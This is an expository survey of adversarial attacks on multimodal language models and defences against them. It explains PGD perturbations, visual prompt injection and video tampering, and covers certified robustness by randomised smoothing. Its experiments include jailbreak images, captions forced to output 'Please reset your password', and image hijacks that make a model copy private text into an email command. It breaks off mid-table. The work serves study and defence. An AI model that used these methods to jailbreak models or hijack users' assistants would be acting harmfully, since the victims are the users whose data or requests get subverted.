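# Adversarial attacks on large multimodal models, defences against them, and benchmarks of tampered input

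## Multimodal models and the inputs that mislead them

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, video or sound as input. People use multimodal models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to describe photographs, read scanned documents, summarise recordings and operate software from screenshots. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail or do what the attacker wants. Research on them began with image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) already treated it as established that a change too small for a person to notice fools the best vision networks with high probability. Multimodal models have the same weakness, and they can fail in more ways than a classifier because they write free text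 and can call other software.

### From pixels to an answer

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model simple enough to follow step by step. When a user gives it a photograph of a parking sign and asks when parking is free, the software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so the model receives 338,688 numbers. The vision encoder, the network that turns an image into vectors for the language model, divides the picture into small squares and produces one vector per square. *Imp* (2024), a report on multimodal models for phones, states that LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 vectors, in a 24-by-24 grid.

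Those vectors do not yet have the form that the language model takes. A connector, in LLaVA-1.5 a network of two layers, converts each of them into a vector of the same length as the ones that stand for words. The original LLaVA used a single matrix for this, and *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes the whole visual side in one line:

$$\mathbf{H}_v = \mathbf{W}\cdot \mathbf{Z}_v, \quad \mathbf{Z}_v = g(\mathbf{X}_v)$$

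Here $\mathbf{X}_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $\mathbf{Z}_v$ its output, $\mathbf{W}$ the learned matrix and $\mathbf{H}_v$ the resulting sequence of visual tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, usually a word or part of one. The 576 visual tokens join the tokens of the user's question in one sequence. As with any text, the language model then computes a probability for every possible next token, outputs one, and repeats until the answer is complete.

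Every step from the pixels to those probabilities is differentiable, so anyone who holds the weights can compute how a small change in any colour value would raise or lower the probability of any given answer. Many attacks need only this calculation. Another weakness is that tokens from the photograph and the question pass through the same layers in one sequence, and the architecture does not firmly separate material to describe from instructions to follow.

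LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, which anyone can download, as its image encoder. Its developers trained the connector first, then the connector and the language model together, but left the encoder unchanged. An attacker can therefore hold an exact copy of the model's first stage without access to LLaVA-1.5 itself. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), describes this as a general problem, since multimodal models inherit the weaknesses of ready-made encoders, and images crafted against an image classifier can fool a multimodal model's encoder.

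Qwen3-VL, a newer open model family, keeps the same three parts, but its connector packs each two-by-two block of visual vectors into one token, and features from three depths of the encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers started from a public encoder and then trained all the parts together, so the public encoder no longer exactly matches the one in the finished model.

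A few recent models have no separate encoder. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied two of them, Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. In Gemma-4 12B, a single linear map sends squares of 48 by 48 pixels straight into the language model. Harwath and colleagues found that the first 12 of the model's 48 layers process pictures and sound almost independently of the accompanying text, much as a dedicated encoder would. An attacker has no shared encoder to download for such models, but the experiments did not test whether this makes them harder to mislead.

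### Video and sound

A minute of video at 25 frames per second contains 1,500 frames. At LLaVA-1.5's rate of 576 tokens per image, that is 864,000 tokens, over three times what Qwen3-VL can hold at once, so developers use only a sample of the frames. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how well models locate events in video, uses one frame per second, and under one of its settings the frames from a 110-second clip can be only about 320 by 320 pixels each. The Qwen2.5-VL models in that study also merge every two consecutive frames. According to the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), the open model MOSS-VL typically takes one or two frames per second, up to a default cap of 256, which is about one frame every 14 seconds if they are spread evenly over an hour.

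A model receives only the frames sampled from a video, so an edit that falls between them has no effect. *What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026), which compares ways of presenting video to six open models, points out that sixteen sampled frames may miss a brief on-screen prompt. In a two-minute video, sixteen frames are 7.5 seconds apart. If an edit does land on a sampled frame, it takes up a sixteenth of the model's visual input. Sampling also complicates comparisons between models, since two models that sample differently receive different frames from the same file. A model that misses an edit may have a poor sampler but a good language model.

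Qwen3-VL and MOSS-VL put timestamps in ordinary text before the video frames to give the language model the time of each frame. The timestamps count from the start of the file, so if someone removes ten seconds from the middle and closes the gap, they continue without a break.

Models reduce sound in a similar way. *WeMM-Video* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which an encoder derived from the speech recogniser Whisper processes audio, sampled 16,000 times per second, in 30-second chunks. Another network then compresses each tenth of a second into one token, and the model interleaves the audio and visual tokens in chronological order. Gemma-4 12B skips the encoder for audio as well and projects 40-millisecond windows directly into the language model.

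A model can accept an input channel but make little use of it. When Pipal and colleagues removed the audio from otherwise identical inputs, performance sometimes fell substantially on recognising hate speech or sarcasm but hardly changed on other tasks. Two of their models could transcribe English speech when asked but rarely identified music. An attack through a channel that a model mostly ignores will probably have little effect, but that is a poor reason to call the model secure.

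### The attack as an optimisation problem

The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, which researchers write as $\delta$. To keep the change small they fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any single colour value, and express it as a fraction of the 255 brightness steps. Under a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. In symbols:

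$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The subscript means that only the largest single change counts. Other measures permit other attacks. For example, a measure that limits how many pixels may change, but not how much each one changes, describes a sticker or patch better than it describes invisible noise across the whole image.

With the budget fixed, Jain and colleagues write the attacker's task in two standard forms. Let $x$ be the input, $F$ the model and $L$ a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given answer. An untargeted attack only wants the model to be wrong:

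$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{true}}\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

A targeted attack wants one particular output of the attacker's choosing:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

For a language model, the natural loss for an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is $-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x+\delta)$, which is small when the model assigns high probability to every token of that answer. A targeted attack is usually harder than an untargeted one because it must produce one specific answer rather than any wrong answer.

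*Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, under which an attack succeeds whenever the output differs from the output on the clean input. This works for a classifier but is too loose for a model that writes sentences, because a harmless rewording would count as a success. In practice, somebody has to judge whether the new answer is wrong, and every attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) depends on that judgement.

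Most attackers with access to the weights solve these problems by projected gradient descent (PGD). They compute the gradient, which gives for each colour value the direction that increases the loss, move every value a small step in that direction, and return any value that has strayed outside the budget to its edge. Then they repeat. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update, here with the loss in the notation used above:

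$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{t}} L(F(x^{t}), y_{\text{true}})\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the permitted region $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)$ around the original. For a targeted attack, the plus becomes a minus and $y_{\text{target}}$ replaces $y_{\text{true}}$. If the earlier colour value of 120 has a budget of eight brightness levels and a step size of two, and the gradient stays positive, it reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128.

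Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. If they are right, PGD is a good test, because a model that withstands it also withstands every other attack of this kind. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, relies on the same reasoning. However, their networks classified handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and extending the conjecture to a model with billions of parameters that answers open questions requires further evidence.

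### Perturbations, text, tampering and corruption

People use the word "attack" for very different alterations, and they also blame attackers for failures that involve no attacker. For example, a model might have to report, from a camera over a loading bay, whether anyone entered after hours.

A computed perturbation changes the brightness of most pixels by a few steps, in a pattern found with PGD or a similar method for a particular model. A person viewing the image does not notice the change, and the pattern would mean nothing to them. It may also have no effect on a different model.

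Someone could also tape a sheet of paper with a sentence on it to a crate. The guard can read it and will probably ignore it. A multimodal model may treat the sentence as a fact about the scene, or follow it as an instruction in place of the user's request, which researchers call visual prompt injection. The attacker needs no gradients and hardly any knowledge of the model. The attack works only if the model can read, so progress in reading documents and screenshots can make models more vulnerable to it.

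Tampering is editing a recording without optimising the edit against any model. For example, an intruder's accomplice might cut the ten seconds in which a person crosses the bay, or replace them with ten seconds of empty floor. The edit could fool a human viewer as easily as the model. The model may describe the edited file accurately but fail to report that the recording was altered. MVTamperBench, a benchmark of tampered video, tests for this failure.

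Accidental corruption, such as rain on the lens, motion blur or heavy compression, also degrades a model's answers. A test with random noise measures how a model copes with ordinary poor conditions, whereas an adversary searches for the worst point in the permitted range. The gap between random and worst-case performance can be wide. Mądry and colleagues found considerably higher loss at the points PGD reached than at random points within the same budget. Good results on blurred images are therefore weak evidence of robustness to computed perturbations.

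These kinds overlap. An attacker can use a model to choose which words to put in a scene and where, so the result is both readable text and a product of computation. Jain and colleagues count text placed in images among adversarial attacks, exclude accidental failures, and have no separate category for tampering with recordings.

### What attackers want and what they can reach

Jain and colleagues describe 65 works in detail and sort them mainly by the attacker's goal. In 20 of them the attacker wants a wrong answer: the question is innocent, and the model misdescribes the picture or invents something. Another 21 concern jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In 14 the attacker wants control over what the model does, which matters most when the model can operate other software. The survey cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues from 2023 in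 which an altered image led a model to use tools such as a calendar although the user had asked for nothing of the kind. The other 11 works deal with poisoned training data, a different attack that takes place before deployment, when someone plants corrupted examples in the material from which a model learns. (These figures add up to 66 because one work appears under two headings.)

The goals overlap in practice. An image that distorts what the model perceives can be used to jailbreak it, and Jain and colleagues classify each work by what they consider its primary aim.

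What an attacker can do depends on access:

- In a white-box attack the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients, so PGD applies directly. The survey counts 16 works of this sort.
- In a black-box attack the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. There are 36 of these. Some attackers send many queries and adjust the input to the replies. Others compute the attack on a surrogate model, an open model that stands in for the target, and hope for transfer, meaning success on a model other than the one they computed it on.
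- Four works assume something in between, such as a known encoder with an unknown language model behind it. Given how many developers build on public encoders, this seems a more realistic assumption than its small share suggests.

The remaining nine works test several levels of access. The large black-box count needs some care, because "black-box" describes only the attacker's access to the target model. An attacker who uses a surrogate has full access to that surrogate and can use its gradients.

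Research has concentrated on images. Of the 65 works Jain and colleagues reviewed, 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio, and only 4 specifically target video. They interpret this as uneven coverage and explicitly not as a ranking of risk, which seems right. Their stated criteria admit only peer-reviewed work in English, so very recent results are likely to be missing. They also ran extra searches for attacks on audio, so their sample probably overrepresents audio. Four works are a small basis for general claims about video.

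### What each kind of evidence can show

The published numbers in the survey's summary table are hard to compare directly. The table mixes attack success rates with drops in accuracy and a similarity score, and one entry says only "consistently high" instead of giving a number. The goals, budgets and judges also differ from row to row, so how researchers obtained a figure matters as much as its size.

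- A gradient attack on an open model shows that a misleading input exists within a stated budget. When the attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack was weak, and the experiment alone often cannot settle which.
- A transfer test on a closed model shows that someone without the weights could mislead that product, in the version available on that day. The vendor may have changed the model since.
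- A controlled test with text or instructions in an image can isolate a cause, provided that the researchers run the same image with and without the text.
- A benchmark compares models on one fixed set of altered files. Nobody searched for the worst case against each model, so a high score is no guarantee against an attacker who does.
- A defence experiment shows resistance to the attacks that its designers tried. It counts for much more if they included an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.
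- A mathematical guarantee covers every perturbation within its budget, including those nobody has thought of. According to Jain and colleagues, such guarantees fit single components like the encoder most naturally, and extending them to a whole system that writes text remains difficult.
- A report from a deployed product shows that an attack worked outside the laboratory. It rarely includes the number of failed attempts, so it cannot supply a rate.

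## What theory explains and what it can guarantee

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference in effect between computed perturbations and random noise of the same size, and it also limits what can be mathematically guaranteed.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ should raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the output the same way:

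$$\mathbf{w}^\top\delta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

Here $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The budget $\varepsilon$ stays the same for a larger image, but the effect on the output grows with $n$.

A 336 by 336 colour image has 338,688 values. Suppose that all the weights have the same size. If the attacker picks the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically moves by only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. The aligned perturbation moves it $\sqrt{n}$, or about 582, times as far. With weights of size 0.001, pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 4/255 on each change, the aligned perturbation moves the output by 5.3 and the random one by about 0.009. The ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal, so 582 is the maximum for an image of this size.

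Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close to linear because designers choose components that behave almost linearly, which makes the networks easier to train. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to PGD with a single step as large as the whole perturbation budget.

On handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is a lot, although people can still read such digits. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out. The error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

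The success of a one-step attack is only indirect evidence of linearity. Many networks are exactly linear inside small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders between them, so a more direct test is to count the borders between an image and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many, and more along the fast gradient direction than along random directions. The premise of the linear explanation, taken strictly, is therefore false for those networks. A weaker version is probably true, because the slopes in neighbouring regions can point roughly the same way, which would let small changes add up.

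### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data. In their account, images contain "non-robust features", which predict the label well but which people cannot interpret and a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a classifier will use a faint texture as readily as the shape of an ear if both predict "cat". An attack then leaves the ear unchanged and replaces the non-robust features of one class with those of another.

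*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) summarises their main evidence, which comes from altered training sets. Networks trained on images containing only the fragile features still classified well, and ordinary training on images containing only the robust features produced fairly robust networks. The linear explanation does not easily account for the second result, because changing only the data should not make a network much less linear.

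The 2023 paper replies to Ilyas and colleagues. It questions whether the fragile features are useful in general, because the features in these datasets came from supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. This objection matters for multimodal models because CLIP learned from images paired with captions, without a fixed set of labels.

The two accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest, since a nearly linear model would add up a fragile pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels. Each also offers a reason why attacks transfer between models. Similar models may end up with similar weights, or models with similar training data may pick up the same fragile patterns. But neither account gives a number for how far an attacker can push a particular model on a particular image, and getting one requires a proof.

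### Randomised smoothing

The most scalable proof technique makes deliberate use of random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, by a vote. They make many copies of the image, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of each copy, run $f$ on all of them and return the most common class:

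$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+z)=c\big), \quad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Plenty of other defences transform the input at random, but this one comes with a theorem.

In the simplest case, there are two classes, A and B, and $f$ returns A on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, where $p_A$ is more than half. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image shifts every copy by $\delta$. The only fact about $f$ that the proof uses is $p_A$, so it must cover the worst classifier consistent with that share, which returns A wherever the shift lowers the density of copies and B wherever the shift raises it. For Gaussian noise, whether the density rises or falls at a point depends only on the point's position along the direction of $\delta$, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

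Along that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ for its inverse. For A to hold a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the border must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the border by $\|\delta\|_2$, the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The share of A falls to

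$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

and stays above one half until the centre reaches the border. No perturbation shorter than the following radius can change the vote:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the inverse normal is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. Cohen and colleagues also proved that this is the largest radius that can be guaranteed without knowing more about $f$, because for any longer perturbation there is some classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed prediction would change.

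A radius of 0.58 covers a change of 148 of the 255 brightness steps to a single colour value, but only a quarter of a step per value if the change is spread evenly over a 336 by 336 image. A change of 4/255 at every value has a Euclidean length of $582 \times 4/255$, or about 9.1, which is roughly sixteen times the radius. The factor 582 is the square root of the number of colour values, the same square root that makes aligned perturbations so effective. Covering this change at the same vote share would require a $\sigma$ of about 3.9, almost four times the full brightness range. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, but they hardly tolerate that much.

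No one can compute $p_A$ exactly either. In practice, one counts votes and takes a statistical lower bound, with a small stated chance (0.1% in most of their experiments) that the bound is wrong. Even if every copy votes for A, establishing a share of 0.99 at that confidence takes nearly 700 copies, and certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify their classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which took 110 seconds per image. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026), a paper on estimating the guaranteed radius with less computation. Classifying an image without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, and accuracy was 65%. The classifier was correct, with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5, on 49%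 of the test images. For a radius of 3, the share fell to 12%, and the extra noise reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 44%. Even within the guaranteed radius, an attacker may still be able to make the vote so close that the system declines to answer.

The theorem holds for any classifier, but it gives a useful radius only for one that stays accurate on noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the need for such training as a main obstacle to certifying off-the-shelf models, which nearly everyone who works with multimodal models uses.

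### Why sentences are harder than labels

Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, applied the method to CLIP, which picks the best match from a user's list of descriptions. This is still classification, so the theorem applies unchanged. Their contribution was to make certification faster when the user changes the descriptions. CLIP's image vectors do not depend on the list, so they stored the vectors of all 100,000 noisy copies of the image and reused them for each new list. They certified the image after the usual rescaling of its pixel values, so their radii are not comparable with Cohen's. They describe CLIP's robustness in the original pixel space as quite limited.

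A model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes. If the user asks about the parking sign, "Parking is free after 6 pm" and "You can park free from 18:00" are different outputs, and a naive vote counts them as different classes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and answers of 20 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ classes. A single wording would rarely win half the votes, even if the answers for all the noisy copies had the same meaning.

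*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having a second language model sort the answers before they are counted. This model can label each answer harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's permitted actions, or group answers that mean the same. It makes mistakes, but the paper proves that the radius remains valid as long as the sorting is wrong less than half the time.

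This result assumes that the sorter errs equally often in both directions, which seems doubtful for safety judgements. Suppose that half of a model's answers are harmful, and that the sorter never misjudges a harmless answer but passes one harmful answer in five. It would then count 60% of the answers as harmless, and the formula would certify that most are harmless when only half are. Anyone using the formula in practice would need to measure each kind of error separately.

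They tested the method on LLaVA 1.6 with requests the model should refuse, keeping the text fixed and adding noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ to the image. For one of the requests they plotted, certification failed because the model mostly complied even with noise alone. They describe the average radius as similar to that of image classifiers. With at most 10,000 noisy copies, the statistical bound alone keeps any radius in this experiment below about 1.6. Spread evenly over a 336 by 336 image, that is less than one brightness step per value. They also found that 100 copies give about half the radius of 10,000, so a weak certificate takes fairly little compute.

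The guarantee belongs to the vote. A user who sends one image to LLaVA 1.6 and reads one answer gets no protection from it.

### Certifying a safety filter or an encoder

Another way to avoid the problem is to certify a component with a simpler output. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certified LLaVA-Guard, a multimodal model that labels a combination of text and image as safe or unsafe. They assumed an attacker who can both perturb the image and append tokens to the text. They proved that separate certificates for the two inputs do not in general guarantee robustness when both are changed, because two changes that are each harmless alone can together change the label. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image, replaces some of the appended tokens at random and computes the worst case over both.

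They built 400 test cases from hateful memes in which the text and the picture each pass the filter alone but fail it together. On the 100 cases where at least one method could certify anything, the average image radius was 3.99 with the text fixed and 3.76 when the attacker may also append one token. These are much larger than the earlier radii, mainly because the decision rule is different. Cohen's vote needs a majority, whereas here the filter reports "unsafe" whenever the estimated share of unsafe votes exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of 0.000046. The radius becomes

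$$R=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

where $p_A$ is now the share of unsafe votes. If half the copies vote "unsafe" and $\sigma$ is 1, a majority rule certifies nothing, but this rule certifies a radius of 3.9. The price is a filter that one unsafe vote in about 22,000 can trigger. The certificate covers only failures to flag unsafe material, and false alarms on harmless material need their own test.

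The guarantees were weaker for text. Almost nothing could be certified once an attacker appended five or more tokens. When the attacker could replace any token in the prompt, the joint method certified robustness to an average of only 0.33 replaced tokens, because changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe or the reverse.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies the vision encoder. It averages the encoder's output vector over noisy copies of the image and proves a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the vectors for the clean and the attacked image (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). The radius is the perturbation length up to which the similarity provably stays at 0.5 or more. Off-the-shelf encoders did poorly, with CLIP averaging a radius of 0.10 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Adding a small network that removes noise before the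 encoder and corrects the vector afterwards raised this average to 0.46 without retraining CLIP.

Such a bound can guarantee which caption is chosen as the closest from a list, but it guarantees much less about free text. A cosine similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and the proof does not limit what a language model may write after receiving a vector turned that far. The certificates also cover one vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives 576.

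| Work | What the certificate covers | Average radius | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nirala and colleagues | CLIP's choice from a list | In rescaled units | 100,000 copies, 67 s; 1.4 s for new wording |
| Seferis and colleagues | Majority verdict on LLaVA 1.6's answers | Below 1.6 | Up to 10,000 answers, each also sorted; 38 s for 1,000 on four A100 GPUs |
| Delattre and colleagues, image only | LLaVA-Guard's "unsafe" verdict | 3.99 | 10,000 copies, 156 s on an H100 GPU |
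| Delattre and colleagues, image and text | The same verdict | 3.76 with one appended token | 10,000 copies, 500 s on an H100 GPU |
| Xia and colleagues, with add-on | Similarity of the encoder's output | 0.36 to 0.51 at $\sigma = 0.5$ | 10,000 encoder runs |

All the stated radii are well below 9.1. Xia and colleagues attacked their protected encoders, with full access to every part, to test whether smoothing protects against larger perturbations than the proofs guarantee. At a perturbation length of 2, the similarity for CLIP stayed above 0.5 on 98% of images, so the protection is considerably stronger than the proof guarantees. The share fell to 58% at length 4 and 5% at length 8.

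## Experiments with full access to the model

A certificate gives a perturbation size below which the output cannot change, and a successful attack gives a size at which it does, so the smallest perturbation that changes the output lies between the two. Researchers with full access to open multimodal models often succeed with perturbations between 1/255 and 4/255, far larger than anyone can certify. The field began with four papers published within a few months of each other in 2023, but the method is easiest to understand from a later, simpler demonstration.

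### A red traffic light, step by step

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a post from January 2026, attacks PaliGemma 2, a small open model from Google. Given a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model correctly answers "stop".

To produce an answer, the language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In this set-up it always outputs the token with the highest score, so the attacker only has to lift "go" above "stop". The loss is the difference between the two scores:

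$$L = -(z_{\text{go}} - z_{\text{stop}})$$

Over 20 steps of PGD on this loss, the scores developed as follows:

| Step | Score of "stop" | Score of "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

At step 4 the model still favours "stop" by odds of almost 4 to 1. By step 20 it favours "go" by about 3,400 to 1. Most of this shift comes from the score of "stop", the correct answer, which falls by 7.6 points after step 4, while the score of "go" rises by only 1.9.

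When NVIDIA replaced "go" with "eject", the same procedure made the model answer "eject". A classifier with two labels could not give an answer outside them, and the developer of a driving system may not have planned for one.

The attacker in this example knows the exact question in advance, has full access to the model and controls every pixel. The attack still worked digitally when the attacker could change only a white square in the picture, which stood in for a sticker. However, NVIDIA considers such a patch unlikely to work as a physical sticker, because it depends on pixel-perfect placement and is sensitive to lighting and camera noise. Optimising the patch under random shifts, rotations and brightness changes makes it more robust.

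### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

An attacker could also try to change the answer by rewording the question, but gradients help much less with words than with pixels. A colour value of 120 can become 121, and the gradient predicts fairly well how such a small step changes the loss. Stored pixels are whole numbers, but their steps are so fine that rounding usually matters only under the smallest perturbation budgets. The model represents each token as a vector, and the attacker can compute a gradient for it, but a small move along that gradient usually leads to a vector that belongs to no word. The attacker then has to jump to a real word, which may be so far away that the gradient's prediction no longer holds.

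Images also give an attacker more possible inputs than text does. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares a 224 by 224 image with the 32 tokens of text that take up the same space in the open model MiniGPT-4. The image has about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible versions and the text at most about $10^{128}$. Even under a budget of 1/255, which lets each colour value change by at most one step, up to $10^{71{,}820}$ versions of the image remain. Having more versions would only slow a blind search, but it helps here because the attacker can use gradients to guide the search.

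In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two existing text attacks on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic language. The attacks could change up to 30 tokens to make Vicuna produce a toxic phrase, but even the better one succeeded in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, they built tests with known solutions. They used brute force to find short inputs that make GPT-2, an older and easier target, output a particular rare token, then checked whether the attacks could find such inputs. The better attack solved 11% of the tests, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna is therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna is robust.

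The same kind of goal was easy to reach through images. Carlini and colleagues started from images of random noise and ran PGD for up to 500 steps to make the model begin its reply with a chosen harmful phrase. They succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They set no meaningful limit on the change to the image, but reported its size as a Euclidean distance, which averaged 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, although these averages differ only by a factor of three to five. Its test for toxicity was also crude, since it counted any reply containing the chosen word, even if the next sentence retracted it.

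Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would break the safety training of text-only models as well. Qi and colleagues compared text and image attacks directly on MiniGPT-4, and their results already suggested a narrower gap than the argument from continuity implies. Their text attack used about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and still reduced the loss less than an image attack limited to 16/255. But on a benchmark of 1,225 prompts, the two produced toxic outputs about equally often, 54.8% of the time with the text and 53.6% with that image. Only image attacks with looser limits were clearly more effective than the text. Qi and colleagues warn that no theory guarantees the advantage of images and that better search methods for text may shrink it.

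### Captions changed by a single brightness step

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) studies attacks on honest users who give a model an image altered by a malicious third party. Someone jailbreaking a model chooses the image and need not care how it looks, but these users must not notice the alteration. The attacks therefore change each pixel value by at most 1/255 or 4/255 of its full range.

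They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model with 9 billion parameters that uses a CLIP encoder. The untargeted attack lowered the probability of a correct caption or answer. It used 500 steps of a PGD variant that sets its own step size, and was tested on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. They scored captions by CIDEr, which measures overlap with captions written by people. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the score fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at a budget of 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. Human captions assigned to the wrong pictures at random score about 3.0, which is higher than the model's score at the larger budget. On a set of questions that need general knowledge, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 1.9% at the smaller budget.

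In the targeted attack, the output had to contain an exact sentence. "Please reset your password" appeared in 51.7% of cases at 1/255 and in all cases at 4/255. A longer false claim about vaccination was harder to produce, appearing in 4.0% of cases at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255.

These rates depend heavily on the number of attack steps. In a smaller test on 100 images at 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein made the model produce the target sentence in 0% of cases after 10 steps, 12% after 100, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. A tester who stopped after 10 steps would have reported that the model resists targeted attacks. They could not run more than 500 steps in the main experiments, so the main figures for 1/255 are probably too low.

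### Images that work whatever the user asks

The captioning attacks used one fixed prompt. A real user may ask anything, so an attacker who plants an image on a website would like it to work for every request. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, added up the loss over a large set of user requests and minimised the total:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{c} L\big(F(x, c),\, B(c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is a user's request and $B(c)$ is the output the attacker wants in reply. The attacks targeted a LLaVA model built on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. They had four aims: to make the model output one exact sentence, to make it copy the user's private text into a command that sends an email, to jailbreak it, and to make it treat a false statement as true.

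The researchers wanted an image that would make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. Writing out thousands of answers consistent with this claim would have been laborious, so they gave the model the claim as a text instruction and recorded the probabilities it assigned to each token. They then optimised the image until the model produced similar probabilities without the instruction. The most successful images also changed the model's answers to related questions. For example, when asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber.

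They tested the exact sentence and the email command on 1,000 new requests each, the jailbreak on 100 and the false statement on 20 questions. The success rates in percent were:

| Budget | Exact sentence | Email command | Jailbreak | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
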